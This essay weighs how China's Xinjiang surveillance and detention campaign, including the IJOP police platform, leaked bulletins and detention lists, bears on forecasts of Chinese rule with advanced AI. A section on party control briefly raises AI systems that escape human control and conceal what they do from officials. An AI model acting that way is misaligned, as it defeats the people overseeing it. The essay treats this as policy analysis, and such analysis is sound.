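Chinese officials defend surveillance in Xinjiang as ordinary crime prevention. In a July 2020 Foreign Ministry text, included in China Daily's *What's false and what's true on China-related human rights matters* (2020), they say that cameras "deter bad guys and protect good people", make residents feel safer and do not single out any ethnic group. They also say that Britain has about six million cameras, one for every ten people, that the largest American airports use facial recognition, and that Xinjiang's efforts are minor by comparison.

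The number of British cameras can be checked, and foreign police do use much of the same equipment, but the comparison leaves out how the police use it. OHCHR cites reports that officers at Xinjiang's checkpoints systematically stopped members of minorities while others passed through "green channels". Human Rights Watch concluded from the IJOP's code that many, if not most, of the behaviours the system monitors have no clear connection to terrorism. A count of cameras also leaves out the 1.1 million officials whom the government, by its own count, "paired up" with 1.6 million local people. The officials visited regularly and often stayed in people's homes, and families told OHCHR that they could not refuse. The claim of wide public support is almost impossible to check, because a pollster would have to ask people under surveillance whether they approve of it.

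Beijing presents itself as the cautious power on AI. Xi urged safeguards at the White House on 24 September 2026 while Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reports that, in China's official summary, Xi said the two countries could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) quotes China's account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports much the same contrast between the leaders as in September.

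The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, describing an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement.

These commitments cover AI that escapes human control or that nations misuse against each other, but they don't limit how officials may use AI on their own citizens. People were in control in Xinjiang too, where officials and local committees decided whom to detain. Requiring a human in every decision would partly address Amodei's worry about enforcers who never refuse. But the agreement Bessent described covers armies, not police, and a few loyal officers would be enough to satisfy it.

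## The case that the record predicts little

Some sceptics reject Beijing's account of the camps and accept that the party-state detained about a million people, many of whom had hurt nobody. But they doubt that the camps show much about how it would rule with advanced AI. They argue that a government nobody could overthrow might behave differently from a frightened one. It might leave foreigners alone, or turn out no worse than any other government with the same power. Some even think that the party's obsession with control would make it more careful with AI.

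### A ruler with nothing to fear

Governments silence critics partly because critics can start movements that bring governments down. Decisive AI capability would remove that danger. If tiny drones could disable anyone who stormed a ministry, and everybody knew it, leaders could let people complain without risking their hold on power. They would have to forbid only violent rebellion, which is far less than China forbids now. On this view, Xinjiang is a poor guide to how a government would rule once it no longer feared being overthrown.

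Even people who find this plausible have doubts, because entrenched authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control and speech that can't change anything is a limited freedom. Someone can also expect some relaxation and still want the United States to lead in AI. Moral progress has often begun with a few people whose ideas most others found absurd or offensive, and a regime that tolerates grumbling may still never let such people change anything. If that regime lasted for centuries, its subjects could be fairly comfortable and still miss most of what a freer society would have discovered.

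Victor Shih, who studies Chinese elite politics at the University of California, San Diego, objects more directly. In a May 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, Shih said that the party tries to preserve its power as well as its survival. In his account, its leaders will turn down a policy that would make scientists more independent or weaken their hold on the banks, even if they would stay in office either way. They will do so even when the result is deaths or slower growth. If Shih is right, the party would keep much of its motive for control even if its survival were guaranteed.

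Another weakness of the argument is that AI would make repression cheaper as well as less necessary. A ruler with only a slight preference for censorship might give it up if enforcing it took two million police officers, but would have little reason to if software could enforce it for almost nothing.

Leaders also face threats from inside the regime. Shih describes Xi's rise as a series of alliances, each formed to remove the most dangerous rival at the time, and says Xi has lately purged some of the generals he had promoted. Drones that can stop a crowd would not protect the leadership from the officer who commands them. Unless the machines reliably obeyed one person, the leadership would have good reason to keep watching its own officials, however much it allowed the public to say.

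### Repression at home and ambition abroad

Much of the alarm about Chinese AI concerns people outside China. In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Arjun Panickssery separates three fears that Americans tend to conflate: that China might overthrow the US government, perhaps as part of dominating the world; that it might become so rich and admired that other countries copy its system; and that it might make its own regime so strong that the United States could never remove it. Panickssery thinks most American AI leaders' statements suggest the first fear, and he sees little evidence for it.

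The case rests on how little China has done abroad. It has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, and one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea, while the United States has more than 700 bases and dozens of allies. China spends 1.7 per cent of its national income on its armed forces, half the American share. It has settled almost all its land borders in central and south-east Asia by compromise, often taking the smaller part of the disputed territory. Panickssery also cites Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, who wrote that Americans feel obliged to spread their values everywhere, whereas China does not claim that its institutions suit anyone else. A commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* concludes that a country which thinks its values are universal may be more likely to impose them on the world.

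Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to Amodei's essay, also argues that being authoritarian at home does not by itself make a country a threat to others. That depends on whether the country is aggressive, and the magazine considers the American record of aggression, from Vietnam to the wars after 2001, far worse than the Chinese one. It adds that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from the party's use of AI.

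Some of this is overstated. Panickssery writes that China has never attacked a country it doesn't border, but a Ming dynasty fleet fought the kingdom of Kotte in Sri Lanka in the fifteenth century. The People's Republic has fought in Korea and against India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, all on its borders, but a state can expand a long way by fighting only its neighbours.

Panickssery concedes a better objection in an addendum. In 1895 a European might have seen no threat in American industrial growth because the United States had almost no army and kept to its own continent. A few decades later, Americans had the power to replace European governments and dismantle their empires. China may have been peaceful because it was weak at sea, or because it was getting rich from trade that a war would have interrupted. Neither reason would hold if China had decisive AI capability. One reader of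 the essay thought it obvious that a China with a monopoly on superintelligence would take over the world if it could do so with little effort, expense or risk.

The most systematic attempt to determine Beijing's aims from its own words is Kang, Wong and Chan's *What Does China Want?* (2025), an article in International Security. They analysed 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches by computer, looking at how officials used three phrases: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". They concluded that China is a status quo power whose aims are limited and mostly concern its borders, sovereignty and trade. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter post defending the article, argues that the peaceful message matters even if it is insincere, because schools and the evening news repeat it to 1.4 billion people, which makes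 it harder for leaders to contradict later.

The journal printed several replies. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, points out that the data show only what China says it wants, and that its leaders may not believe what they want the public to believe. Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall object that Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms, which a count of the country's name will miss. Another objection in the exchange, published as Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), in *Correspondence*, is that Beijing has taken more risks as its capabilities have grown, as its clashes with neighbours show. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Report 2025* (2025) finds a less military ambition in Beijing's efforts to write party principles into the documents of international bodies and put Chinese officials in charge of those bodies.

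I think the sceptics are right that camps in Xinjiang are poor evidence of a plan to rule Americans, but this only means the forecast covers fewer people, not that it is less severe for them. A party-state that cares mostly about its own territory could still use AI on the 1.4 billion people who live there. Beijing also counts Taiwan, a democracy of some 23 million people, as Chinese territory, so its record of treating disloyal populations at home is relevant to Taiwan too.

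### Any government might abuse unchecked AI

Some commenters who replied to Tomás B.'s question on LessWrong reject the comparison between Chinese and American control. One argued that a superintelligence would be so much more powerful than any human institution that the differences between political systems would nearly disappear. Both the Communist Manifesto and the Federalist Papers assume a world without superintelligence. If the commenter is right, Xinjiang is evidence about what governments in general, not just Beijing, do with power over people they fear.

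Another commenter in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* applied the same inference to the United States, which has a detention camp at Guantanamo Bay. Few people conclude from this that an American AI would build such camps all over the world, and the commenter thought a well-aligned AI could deal with terrorism by milder means. By the same reasoning, China may have used camps in Xinjiang because it lacked less crude methods.

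The two cases differ enormously in scale. Guantanamo has held fewer than 800 men since 2002, and lawyers and reporters have challenged it throughout. A closer American parallel is the internment of about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, during the Second World War. The internment shows that a democracy can lock up an ethnic minority without trial when it feels threatened. But the government released them by the end of the war or soon after, and Congress later apologised and paid compensation.

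Even if any government might abuse unchecked AI, some could be more likely to than others. If the chance were 30 per cent for one government and 60 per cent for another, both would be frightening, but it would still matter a great deal which got such AI first. To show that the record is irrelevant, a sceptic has to argue that absolute power makes the chances nearly equal, and that claim about human nature needs its own evidence.

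Such evidence is scarce, because hardly any government has had that kind of advantage. The nearest case is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945, and China has never been in a comparable position. A commenter in the same discussion cites the monopoly in the United States' favour, because the country mostly let others run their own affairs. But the monopoly was short, the early stock of bombs was small and the Soviet army was strong, so the United States may have held back as much from weakness as from principle.

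In reply, Jackson Wagner argues more from time than from character, saying that Americans will have several chances to change their government before anyone's rule becomes permanent, while the Chinese may have none. Other commenters answered that the current American administration is far more willing than earlier ones to push against its legal limits, so confidence based on the past fifty years may be out of date. Erich Grunewald doubts that anyone really chooses between an American and a Chinese AGI. Grunewald thinks the usual choice is whether an American AGI arrives six to twelve months before a Chinese one or three to six months before it.

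### A party afraid of losing control

Many AI researchers worry most that an advanced system will pursue its own aims and escape human control. The party's obsession with power could be an advantage here. A government that can't tolerate an independent bank or church is unlikely to welcome an independent machine, so the worse one thinks of the party's motives, the more one might trust it to keep AI under control.

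Shih's interview is the main evidence. Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier whom Shih expects to oversee advanced AI, said in a speech at Davos that China should invest in the technology but not go all out before it knows where the brakes are. Shih thinks the leadership fears that someone in China, abroad or even within the party will use AI to take power from it. He expects the leadership to place people in every government agency and company that uses advanced AI, with authority to stop the system. Shih is "all but certain" that the AI company DeepSeek already has someone who can shut its system down, because every major Chinese internet company does.

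China also has formal rules for AI. *Chinese AI*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Brian Tse of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, describes tests that consumer AI products must pass before release. At the time, these went further than any American legal requirement but roughly matched what the leading American companies were doing voluntarily. China's national standards name loss of control as a catastrophic risk. The podcast's host points to Beijing's refusal to buy Nvidia's H20 chips as a sign that it isn't racing regardless of the consequences, though it might equally be a sign that Beijing wants its own chip industry.

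The brakes Shih describes are meant for a different problem. Asked what would make officials shut down an AI, Shih gave the example of one that produced material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors could remove it. An official trained to spot forbidden content may be bad at spotting a system that conceals what it is doing. Officials who do see a problem may also keep quiet, since reporting it could delay a project that Xi wants and mark them as troublemakers. Shih also agrees that the leadership is keen to develop AI and will spend heavily on it.

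If the party does keep its AI obedient, though, the risk from machines that nobody controls would fall. But an obedient AI in the hands of a party obsessed with control is what Amodei and Aschenbrenner fear. That obsession makes one disaster less likely and the other more likely. So this argument still relies on the party's past conduct as evidence, and differs from the warnings mainly over which danger is greater.

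### When evidence should change a forecast

Many of these disputes depend on a rule from probability theory. Evidence supports a hypothesis only if it was more likely under that hypothesis than under a rival one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that evidence comes to support a hypothesis by undermining the alternatives. An observation that every hypothesis predicts equally well should not change a forecast, however shocking it is.

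The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | hypothesis 1) ÷ P(evidence | hypothesis 2)

An observer can update a forecast by multiplying the odds held before seeing the evidence by this ratio. In an example with invented numbers, the observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a government would keep repressing people after every threat had gone and an 80 per cent chance that it would stop, so the odds are 1 to 4. The observer then learns that the government kept its controls through ten peaceful years. If the chance of this was 60 per cent under the first hypothesis and 20 per cent under the second, the ratio is 3. The new odds are 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43 per cent. The evidence has more than doubled the observer's estimate, but the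 first hypothesis is still less likely than not.

Official speeches about peace, for example, have a ratio near 1. A reader of Pekingnology remarked that rising powers seldom announce that they want to dominate, and that Chinese official language would probably look much the same whether or not Beijing had such plans. The 12,000 articles that Kang and colleagues studied don't help much, because the party decides what its newspapers print. The articles are closer to one observation repeated many times than to 12,000 separate ones.

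### Three hypotheses about the party-state

The arguments so far rely on different ideas of why the party-state represses people. Three of them cover most of the ground.

Hypothesis A is that the party treats control as an end in itself and wants to supervise everything that could become independent of it, whether or not its rule is in danger. Shih's account of leaders who protect their power even when their survival is not at stake fits this hypothesis best. With decisive AI capability, such a party would closely supervise everyone it could reach, including the Han majority, because cost had been the main constraint, and it would not relax once it was safe. Hypothesis A also gives the most reason to fear for foreigners, at least those whose independence the party finds inconvenient.

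Under hypothesis B, control rises and falls with the threat that leaders perceive. The party-state cracked down in Xinjiang because it feared attacks, separatism and militants abroad, and it would ease off once it felt safe. Decisive AI capability should then lead to less repression in the long run. The years before that could still be repressive, since a government in a close race with the United States would not feel safe. Better surveillance might also make leaders more fearful for a time, because a system that reads everyone's messages will find a great deal of previously unnoticed disloyalty.

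Hypothesis C is that the party aims to assimilate particular peoples by force. It wants Uyghurs, Tibetans and some others to give up the languages, religious habits and loyalties that set them apart, and the camps were one way to do this. If the party had decisive AI capability, life for most Han might change little, but the state could check what language a Uyghur family speaks at home and what the parents teach their children. Repression would end once these peoples were no longer distinct. Some people who judge the far future by the total number of people in it conclude that persecution of minorities would hardly affect the sum. They expect nearly everyone under the party's rule to be Han by then, partly because they assume the assimilation will have succeeded.

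The three hypotheses can be true together. Fear may explain why mass detention began in 2017, and a wish to assimilate may explain whom the authorities chose to detain. But the sceptical arguments don't combine easily, because the hope that a secure ruler would relax depends on hypothesis B, while the hope that the party would keep tight control of AI is strongest under hypothesis A.

Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, recommended a simple way to compare explanations like these. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (1999), Heuer tells analysts to draw up a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and to look for "diagnostic" items, those that are likely under some hypotheses and unlikely under others. For Xinjiang, the table might begin like this:

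| Observation | A: control as an end | B: response to threat | C: assimilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass detention in Xinjiang after a wave of attacks | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Equally intrusive policing of quiet Han regions | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Controls in Xinjiang ease after several years without attacks | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely until assimilation is well advanced |
| Pressure on language and religion continues after the camps close | Likely | Less likely | Very likely |

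The camps, the best-known part of the record, do little to distinguish the three. Events elsewhere in China and events afterwards are much more useful.

Hypothesis B is the hardest to test, because its defenders can explain any lasting control by lasting fear. Continued repression counts against it only if there is some sign that leaders privately thought the danger had passed, such as internal speeches or cuts in police spending. Heuer also warns that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and an analyst who never lists the right explanation can't arrive at it. For instance, officials competing for promotion might have made the campaign much larger than anyone at the top intended.

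### The factual questions

Evidence from Xinjiang can't settle whether Beijing would try to rule foreigners, whether an American government would behave better, or whether anyone can keep a superintelligence obedient. It bears much more directly on these questions:

1. Did software choose the people whom officials detained, or did it mostly supply reasons for choices that local committees would have made anyway? Anthropic's argument is much stronger if the software was decisive.
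2. How many people did the party-state detain, and did the orders come from Xi or from a regional secretary? The reasons that officials recorded for each detention also help to separate fear of violence from a wish to assimilate.
3. Does the social credit system score every citizen's loyalty, as many people abroad believe? That would strongly support hypothesis A. A system that mainly pursues unpaid debts and breaches of regulations would not.
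4. Do police in the rest of China use the same methods on Han who have no connection with separatism? If they do, hypothesis C is at best incomplete, and the forecast applies to far more people.
5. What kept the party-state from watching and detaining even more people: too few staff, too little money, poor data, or no wish to go further? AI would remove only some of these limits.
6. Did repression ease once the attacks had stopped and the camps had closed? Hypothesis B predicts that it did. Hypothesis A predicts that it did not, and hypothesis C that it moved from the camps into schools, homes and mosques.

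## How the police data platform led to detention

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform generated lists of suspicious people, and officials decided what to do about them. In 2017 officials had orders to send a person to a camp whenever they could not rule out suspicion, so the platform had a large influence on who went to the camps. It probably had much less influence on how many people went, which depended more on arrest quotas and on how fast the authorities could build camps.

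### What went into the platform

Much of what outsiders know about the data comes from the phone app through which officials reported to the platform. The main study of the app is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), for which Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered a version dated 20 November 2017. The researchers had no username, so they never logged in or saw a real person's record. They worked from the source code and the screens they could rebuild. The central system, which receives the data and sends out the alerts, remains "largely a black box" to them.

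Machines supplied part of the platform's data, including pictures from street cameras, records from checkpoints, and readings from "wifi sniffers", which note the identifying address of every phone or laptop nearby. The platform also had records of electricity use and parcel deliveries, including x-ray photographs of the parcels. Petrol stations made drivers swipe an identity card before filling up. At some checkpoints, gates called "data doors" read the serial numbers of people's phones without their knowledge as they walked through.

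Officials entered the rest of the data through an app. From 2014, the region sent 200,000 officials from government offices and state companies to visit households regularly. The app's options for where they were collecting the information included a home visit, the street and a political education camp. It also had fields for details such as the person's height in centimetres, blood type, political affiliation, bank account and car colour. Every entry was linked to a national identity number, so the platform could combine a petrol receipt, a phone record and an official's remark about the same person.

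The authorities also collected DNA, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65. They presented one such programme, "Physicals for All", as a health service. *Revealed*, a January 2021 investigation by The Intercept, contradicted that description using a leaked Urumqi police database. The database held 52 gigabytes of data in nearly 250 million rows and ran on software from Landasoft, a private company. In one file, police plan to use the IJOP for a "physical checkup" of students returning for a new term, and commit to telling the national security team about any suspicious labels.

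The same database has the best figures on phone searches. Police plugged phones into a device they called the "anti-terrorism sword", which copied contacts and messages and compared pictures, videos and documents with a list of prohibited items. The results went into the IJOP. In one week of April 2018, police in Qidaowan, a neighbourhood of about 30,000 people, searched the phones of 2,057 people and ran facial recognition on 935, but found no suspects. Elsewhere in the city, officers worried that they were annoying people by checking them three times in a night.

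Some residents went back to simple phones to avoid the checks. This was also risky, because the app's categories of suspicious people included those who had stopped using their smartphones.

### The rules that raised a flag

That category is one of 36 "person types" in the app, the last of which is "Other". A few of the types clearly relate to security, such as knowing how to weld and make explosives. Many concern religion, such as unofficial imams, people who made the pilgrimage to Mecca without state permission, and people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Others describe behavior, such as seldom using the front door, or suddenly selling everything and moving away. One covers people who, for no apparent reason, don't take up government benefits or come to party events. Another covers people who have been in a political education camp, so they could count as suspicious even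 after officials had released them.

The app also lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, Skype and iMessage, which comes installed on every iPhone. A woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Inzhu said police found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He told them that new phones abroad came with it. They asked for a receipt, and she sent one. Shortly afterwards the authorities took him to a camp.

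The app also directed officials to investigate the relatives of people who had moved, gone abroad, opened a new phone account or could not be reached by phone. These checks could lead people to do things that the rules treated as suspicious. An official rang the mother of a young woman abroad and asked how long the mother had had her phone number. When she said 11 years, the official said it was seven and called her a liar. Frightened, she cut off the call, then got a new SIM card using her son's identity card. Two days later police detained the mother and son for buying the SIM card and using it to call her daughter.

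Four bulletins from June 2017 show the platform applying such rules to the whole region at once. They belong to the China Cables, a set of classified documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published in November 2019. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) reports that a search found 4,122 people who had opened and closed a phone account at least three times on the same identity card. In *Bulletin No. 2* (2017), the Command reports using the platform to find 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had become foreign citizens and applied for Chinese visas. Officials had established that 75 of them were in China, including 26 Turkish, 23 Australian and three American citizens.

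In *Bulletin No. 20* (2017), the Command describes a two-stage search for users of the file-sharing app Zapya. The platform first counted 1,869,310 Uyghur users since July 2016. It then compared them with groups that already worried the police, such as unofficial imams, fugitives and people with contacts abroad, and found 40,557 users with "harmful tags", or 2.2 per cent. Officials had to investigate each of them individually and report back within three days. The Strategist wrongly gives the 1,869,310 users screened as the number flagged.

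This correction raises the maximum possible share of terrorists among the people flagged from 0.7 per cent to 32 per cent. The true share must have been far lower, because the government's 12,995 terrorism arrests cover five years and there is no reason to think that everyone arrested had used the app. The Command counted only 32 people who had joined terrorist organisations. Still, the platform greatly narrowed the list of people to investigate before police visited anyone. The largest group in the Command's breakdown, 26,602 people, is labelled "criminal detainees", which suggests that the narrowing relied heavily on existing police records.

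### Who investigated, and who decided

The regional party leadership sent the bulletins to the party secretaries, security chiefs and police chiefs of each prefecture, with handwritten notes from Zhu Hailun, the region's top security official, urging them to be quick. Police officers, neighbourhood or village committees and the visiting officials shared the checking at a much lower level. Radio Free Asia's *Report documents extensive grassroots policing of Uyghurs in Xinjiang* calls this arrangement the "Trinity". The Command also told localities to use the "ten household joint defence", which grouped families in tens for security work.

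The app sent officials "investigative missions" for routine alerts. If a household had used an unusual amount of electricity, the official saw the meter readings, went to ask why, and picked an answer from a menu. The options included new appliances, renovation, "farmer", and tools with no reasonable domestic use. The official then noted whether the police should investigate further. For a person flagged at a checkpoint, the code lists three responses: collect more information, hold the person for questioning, or arrest them at once.

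In Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020), an official who did this work says that in the early days, if the evaluators labelled someone suspicious, the village committee and the police took that person into custody. Human Rights Watch found no sign that prosecutors or courts took part in these decisions. This contradicts the government's August 2019 white paper, which gave both a role.

The orders for doubtful cases probably mattered more than any rule in the software. In Bulletins No. 2 and No. 20, the Command told officials to put people into "concentrated" training if they could not rule out suspicion. This reversed the usual burden of proof, because officials needed evidence to leave someone at home, and it is very hard to prove that a person has no connection with terrorism. Clearing someone was also risky for officials, since the authorities detained those they considered disloyal during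 the campaign, and minority officials were especially exposed.

In March 2017, a woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T received four calls from a foreign number, and the authorities logged their length to the second. The platform flagged her for "links to sensitive countries". Around the recorded date of her detention, police interrogated her and asked specifically about her sister, who lives abroad. They sent her to a camp. Human Rights Watch later called the foreign number, and the sister answered. She had heard through an intermediary that Ms. T was now working in a factory five days a week and could go home only at weekends. The sister believes this is forced labour, because Ms. T had been training for a different career. The record does not include the name of any official who chose the camp, or any offence beyond the calls.

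Neighbourhood committees could impose punishments beyond internment in a camp. In 2017, officials caught 18-year-old Anayit Abliz using a file-sharing app and interned him. His neighbourhood committee, nominally a voluntary body providing local services, later "sentenced" him to three years in prison, according to The Strategist. While he was held, committee officials visited his family six times in one week to check whether they were emotionally stable. The notes to the underlying research, reproduced by China Digital Times, cite a police station record dated 16 November 2018 for the case. The Intercept also found signs of fixed terms for other people in re-education, although the government had said that release depended on a trainee's progress.

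Police could also keep watching a person after finding no reason to suspect him. In 2018 the IJOP sent police in Urumqi an order to investigate a WeChat group in which somebody had offered free travel to Yunnan, a province in the south-west. The police rounded up one Uyghur man, who had no criminal record and had never heard of the group. They wrote that they had no suspicion of him. They still took his phone and had an official visit and watch his household, apparently because his eldest sister had invited another couple, who were sent to a camp, to an online religious discussion group.

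### One week in June 2017

The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) reports what happened to the people the platform named in the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang between 19 and 25 June 2017. It can therefore show how often a flag led to a camp that week, which individual cases can't. Beijing called the China Cables, which include the bulletin, a fabrication. James Mulvenon, a specialist in authenticating classified Chinese documents, told ICIJ that they matched the official templates in every respect.

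| Prefecture | People flagged | Sent to camps | Share sent to camps | Criminally detained | Not yet possible to detain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 | 68% | none listed | 4,156 |
| Hotan | 3,282 | 2,475 | 75% | 542 | 237 |
| Kizilsu | 2,596 | 737 | 28% | 85 | 825 |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,306 | 55% | 79 | 290 |
| Total as stated | 24,412 | 15,683 | 64% | 706 | 5,508 |

Of the 24,412 people named, officials sent 64.2 per cent to camps, put 706 (2.9 per cent) in criminal detention and placed 2,096 (8.6 per cent) under surveillance. They had not yet been able to detain another 22.6 per cent. The remaining 419 people (1.7 per cent) have no stated outcome. ICIJ describes the 706 as formally arrested, but criminal detention is the stage before formal arrest.

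The document contains some errors. The prefecture figures for people flagged add up to 24,612, 200 more than the stated total. The figures for surveillance add up to 2,148 instead of 2,096, and two of them reappear in the next list, so somebody probably miscopied them. The English translation also lists Kashgar twice among the people not yet detained, and the second entry must be Kizilsu. These errors don't change the overall finding. Even with the higher total, 63.7 per cent of the people flagged were sent to camps, and the figures for camps and criminal detention match their stated totals.

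Most of the 5,508 people whom officials had not detained had not been cleared either. Some had moved away or could not be identified. Others were dead, but someone was still using their documents. Public officials and university students were described as "difficult to handle". Excluding these 5,508 people, officials sent 83 per cent to a camp.

The bulletin has no category for people officials investigated and found harmless. In Kashgar, the camps, surveillance and pending cases account for all 16,354 names. Across all four prefectures, officials can have cleared at most the 419 people with no stated outcome, or 619 (2.5 per cent) if the higher total is right. It is much more likely that local officials had almost no way to report a false alarm than that the system was as precise as the Chinese authorities claim. Officials also reported on nearly all these people within the week, which left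 little time to investigate anyone.

But prefectures treated their lists very differently. Hotan sent three-quarters of the people on its list to camps, while Kizilsu sent little more than a quarter. Hotan also accounted for 542 of the 706 criminal detentions, while Kashgar, with a list five times as long, reported none. The lists may have contained different kinds of people, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Local officials seem to have had real discretion, even under orders like these.

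One intense week early in the campaign, in one part of Xinjiang, is a poor basis for estimating the total number of detainees. The official who spoke to Human Rights Watch said that colleagues later rarely marked anybody as suspicious. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they would go to his house and ask whether he had been working in the fields for the last few days. If he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine. The 64 per cent applies to people whom the regional authorities had listed as suspicious in June 2017. A routine alert about electricity or a switched-off phone probably led to a camp far less often, especially after the first year.

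### The reasons on the Aksu and Karakax lists

The Aksu List is a spreadsheet from late 2018 that lists more than 2,000 people in one part of Aksu prefecture. Everybody on it had been in a camp, so it contains nothing about people whom officials flagged and left alone. It gives the reason for each detention, usually in a sentence or two, and the batch in which the IJOP selected them. An anonymous source sent it to Radio Free Asia, which passed it to Human Rights Watch in 2020.

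Human Rights Watch checked the list's authenticity in several ways. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of the names as those of close relatives. Two of the nearly 200 identity numbers also appeared on a public blacklist run by China's Supreme People's Court, about the same match rate as for the Karakax List. The source had also sent recordings whose embedded coordinates matched a known camp in Aksu. A forger might have faked one of these pieces of evidence, but Ms. T's sister also answered the phone, which a forger would have struggled to arrange.

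The platform had flagged most of the people on the list because of their communications or relationships, or because they had travelled or stayed with someone whom the authorities considered suspicious. Officials gave "terrorism" or "extremism" as the reason for about 10 per cent, just over 200 people, but did not accuse any of them of committing, plotting or supporting violence. About one in five of this group had downloaded or shared forbidden material. The rest were related to someone who had, or to someone whom police had detained for terrorism or extremism.

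The remaining reasons are more varied. Officials detained one man because he had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s and let his wife wear a veil in the early 2000s. They detained a woman because in 2013 she had gone to Kashgar once and stayed overnight in Hotan once. They detained another man for not paying the rent on his land, some people for being "generally untrustworthy", and some for having been born after the 1980s.

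In the Karakax List, from around June 2019, officials assess whether internees with relatives abroad should stay in detention. Associated Press reporters used the list to reconstruct the case of Memtimin Emer, an elderly imam who preached that Islam was a religion of peace and bought coal for poor neighbours in winter. The South China Morning Post reported that the authorities locked him up along with his three sons living in China. The list mentions the IJOP repeatedly, so officials used the platform in deciding whom to release as well as whom to detain.

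### Simple rules or machine learning

Experts disagree about how sophisticated the platform was. Mulvenon called it a "cybernetic brain" that uses machine learning and replaces human judgement. After seeing the app's code, Human Rights Watch thought that much of the system ran on simple "if a, then b" conditions and that it might be less sophisticated than the authorities advertised.

The bulletins fit the second view better. To find everyone who has closed three phone accounts, or everyone who appears both on a list of Zapya users and on a list of unofficial imams, an ordinary database is enough. Bulletin No. 14 does contain a hint of something more complicated, since the Command told prefectures to treat people according to the "harmful weights" of their tags, and more severely if they had several. The Command gives no formula, but a scheme of this kind usually looks like this:

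danger score = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + w₃t₃ + …

Each t is 1 if the person has that tag and 0 if not, and each w is the tag's weight. In a rule-based system, an official decides that being an unofficial imam counts for, say, five points and using Zapya for one. In a system that learns, a program sets the weights so that the scores best match the outcomes of past cases. Nobody outside has seen how the authorities set their weights.

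Even a program that learned from data would have had few examples of attacks, which it was supposed to predict. It could have been trained on the many people police had detained, but then it would have learned to imitate the police, including their mistakes. The authorities do seem to have wanted better prediction. In 2017, China Electronics Technology Group, the state company that built the platform, helped set up a laboratory in Urumqi, which gave out 16 research grants. The topics suggest that police hoped to forecast behaviour from the way people meet and move. They would hardly have needed to research this if the IJOP could already do it.

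Facial recognition does rely on learned patterns, but it identifies people rather than predicting what they will do. Human Rights Watch's 2019 study first said that the app used Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii, to compare faces with identity photographs. Megvii replied that the account in the code had never been active. Human Rights Watch then found that the Face++ code was in the log-in function and did not work, and it corrected the study. The app could still match faces to photographs by other means, so the error concerned only the supplier.

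How often the platform erred depends on what it was for. On all the available evidence, it was bad at finding people who were planning violence. The Aksu List contains no one accused of that, and a week of phone searches in Qidaowan produced no suspects. Nobody can calculate an error rate, because there is no independent count of people who were planning attacks. Faulty records made things worse. When a name belonged to a dead person or an identity card didn't match, the Command called such cases "risks within risks" and ordered officials to pursue them, instead of concluding that the data might be wrong.

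If the purpose was to find people who prayed outside state supervision, had family abroad or were hard to keep track of, the platform made far fewer mistakes. Ms. T, for example, had in fact received four calls from another country.

### Whether the platform chose the victims

Maya Wang, the Human Rights Watch researcher who led the work on the app, called predictive policing platforms "a pseudo-scientific fig leaf" for repressing Turkic Muslims. On this reading, the authorities had already decided to detain people in large numbers, and the software made the result look scientific. The official's account, published by Human Rights Watch, supports this. The official said the authorities at first arrested people who spread terrorist videos or gave money to militants. Then every locality got a quota, and they began to arrest people "randomly", including drunks, brawlers and people who were lazy,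 and accused them of extremism. This is one person's memory, but it would explain why officials in Aksu wrote down reasons as vague as "generally acting suspiciously". Somebody must also have told an official that a man had studied the Quran in the 1980s, since no camera or phone record could have revealed it.

The other reading is that the software did select people. A village committee could not have known how many seconds Ms. T spent on the phone, or who had closed three phone accounts. It would not have drawn up a list of 24,412 names in a week. Wang seems to accept part of this, since she also said that technology had "turbocharged" the repression. Her two remarks are compatible, because a system that is useless at predicting terrorism can still be very good at finding people to detain.

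Many of the people sent to the camps would probably have gone even if the platform had never existed, because local officials already knew who the unofficial imams were, who had been in prison and who had too many children. Most of those whom the platform flagged for a foreign call or a phone app probably would not have gone, although officials with a quota to fill might have taken somebody else instead. The reasons on the Aksu List suggest that this second group was large but don't show how large, because officials could also have learned about people's relatives and journeys from their neighbours.

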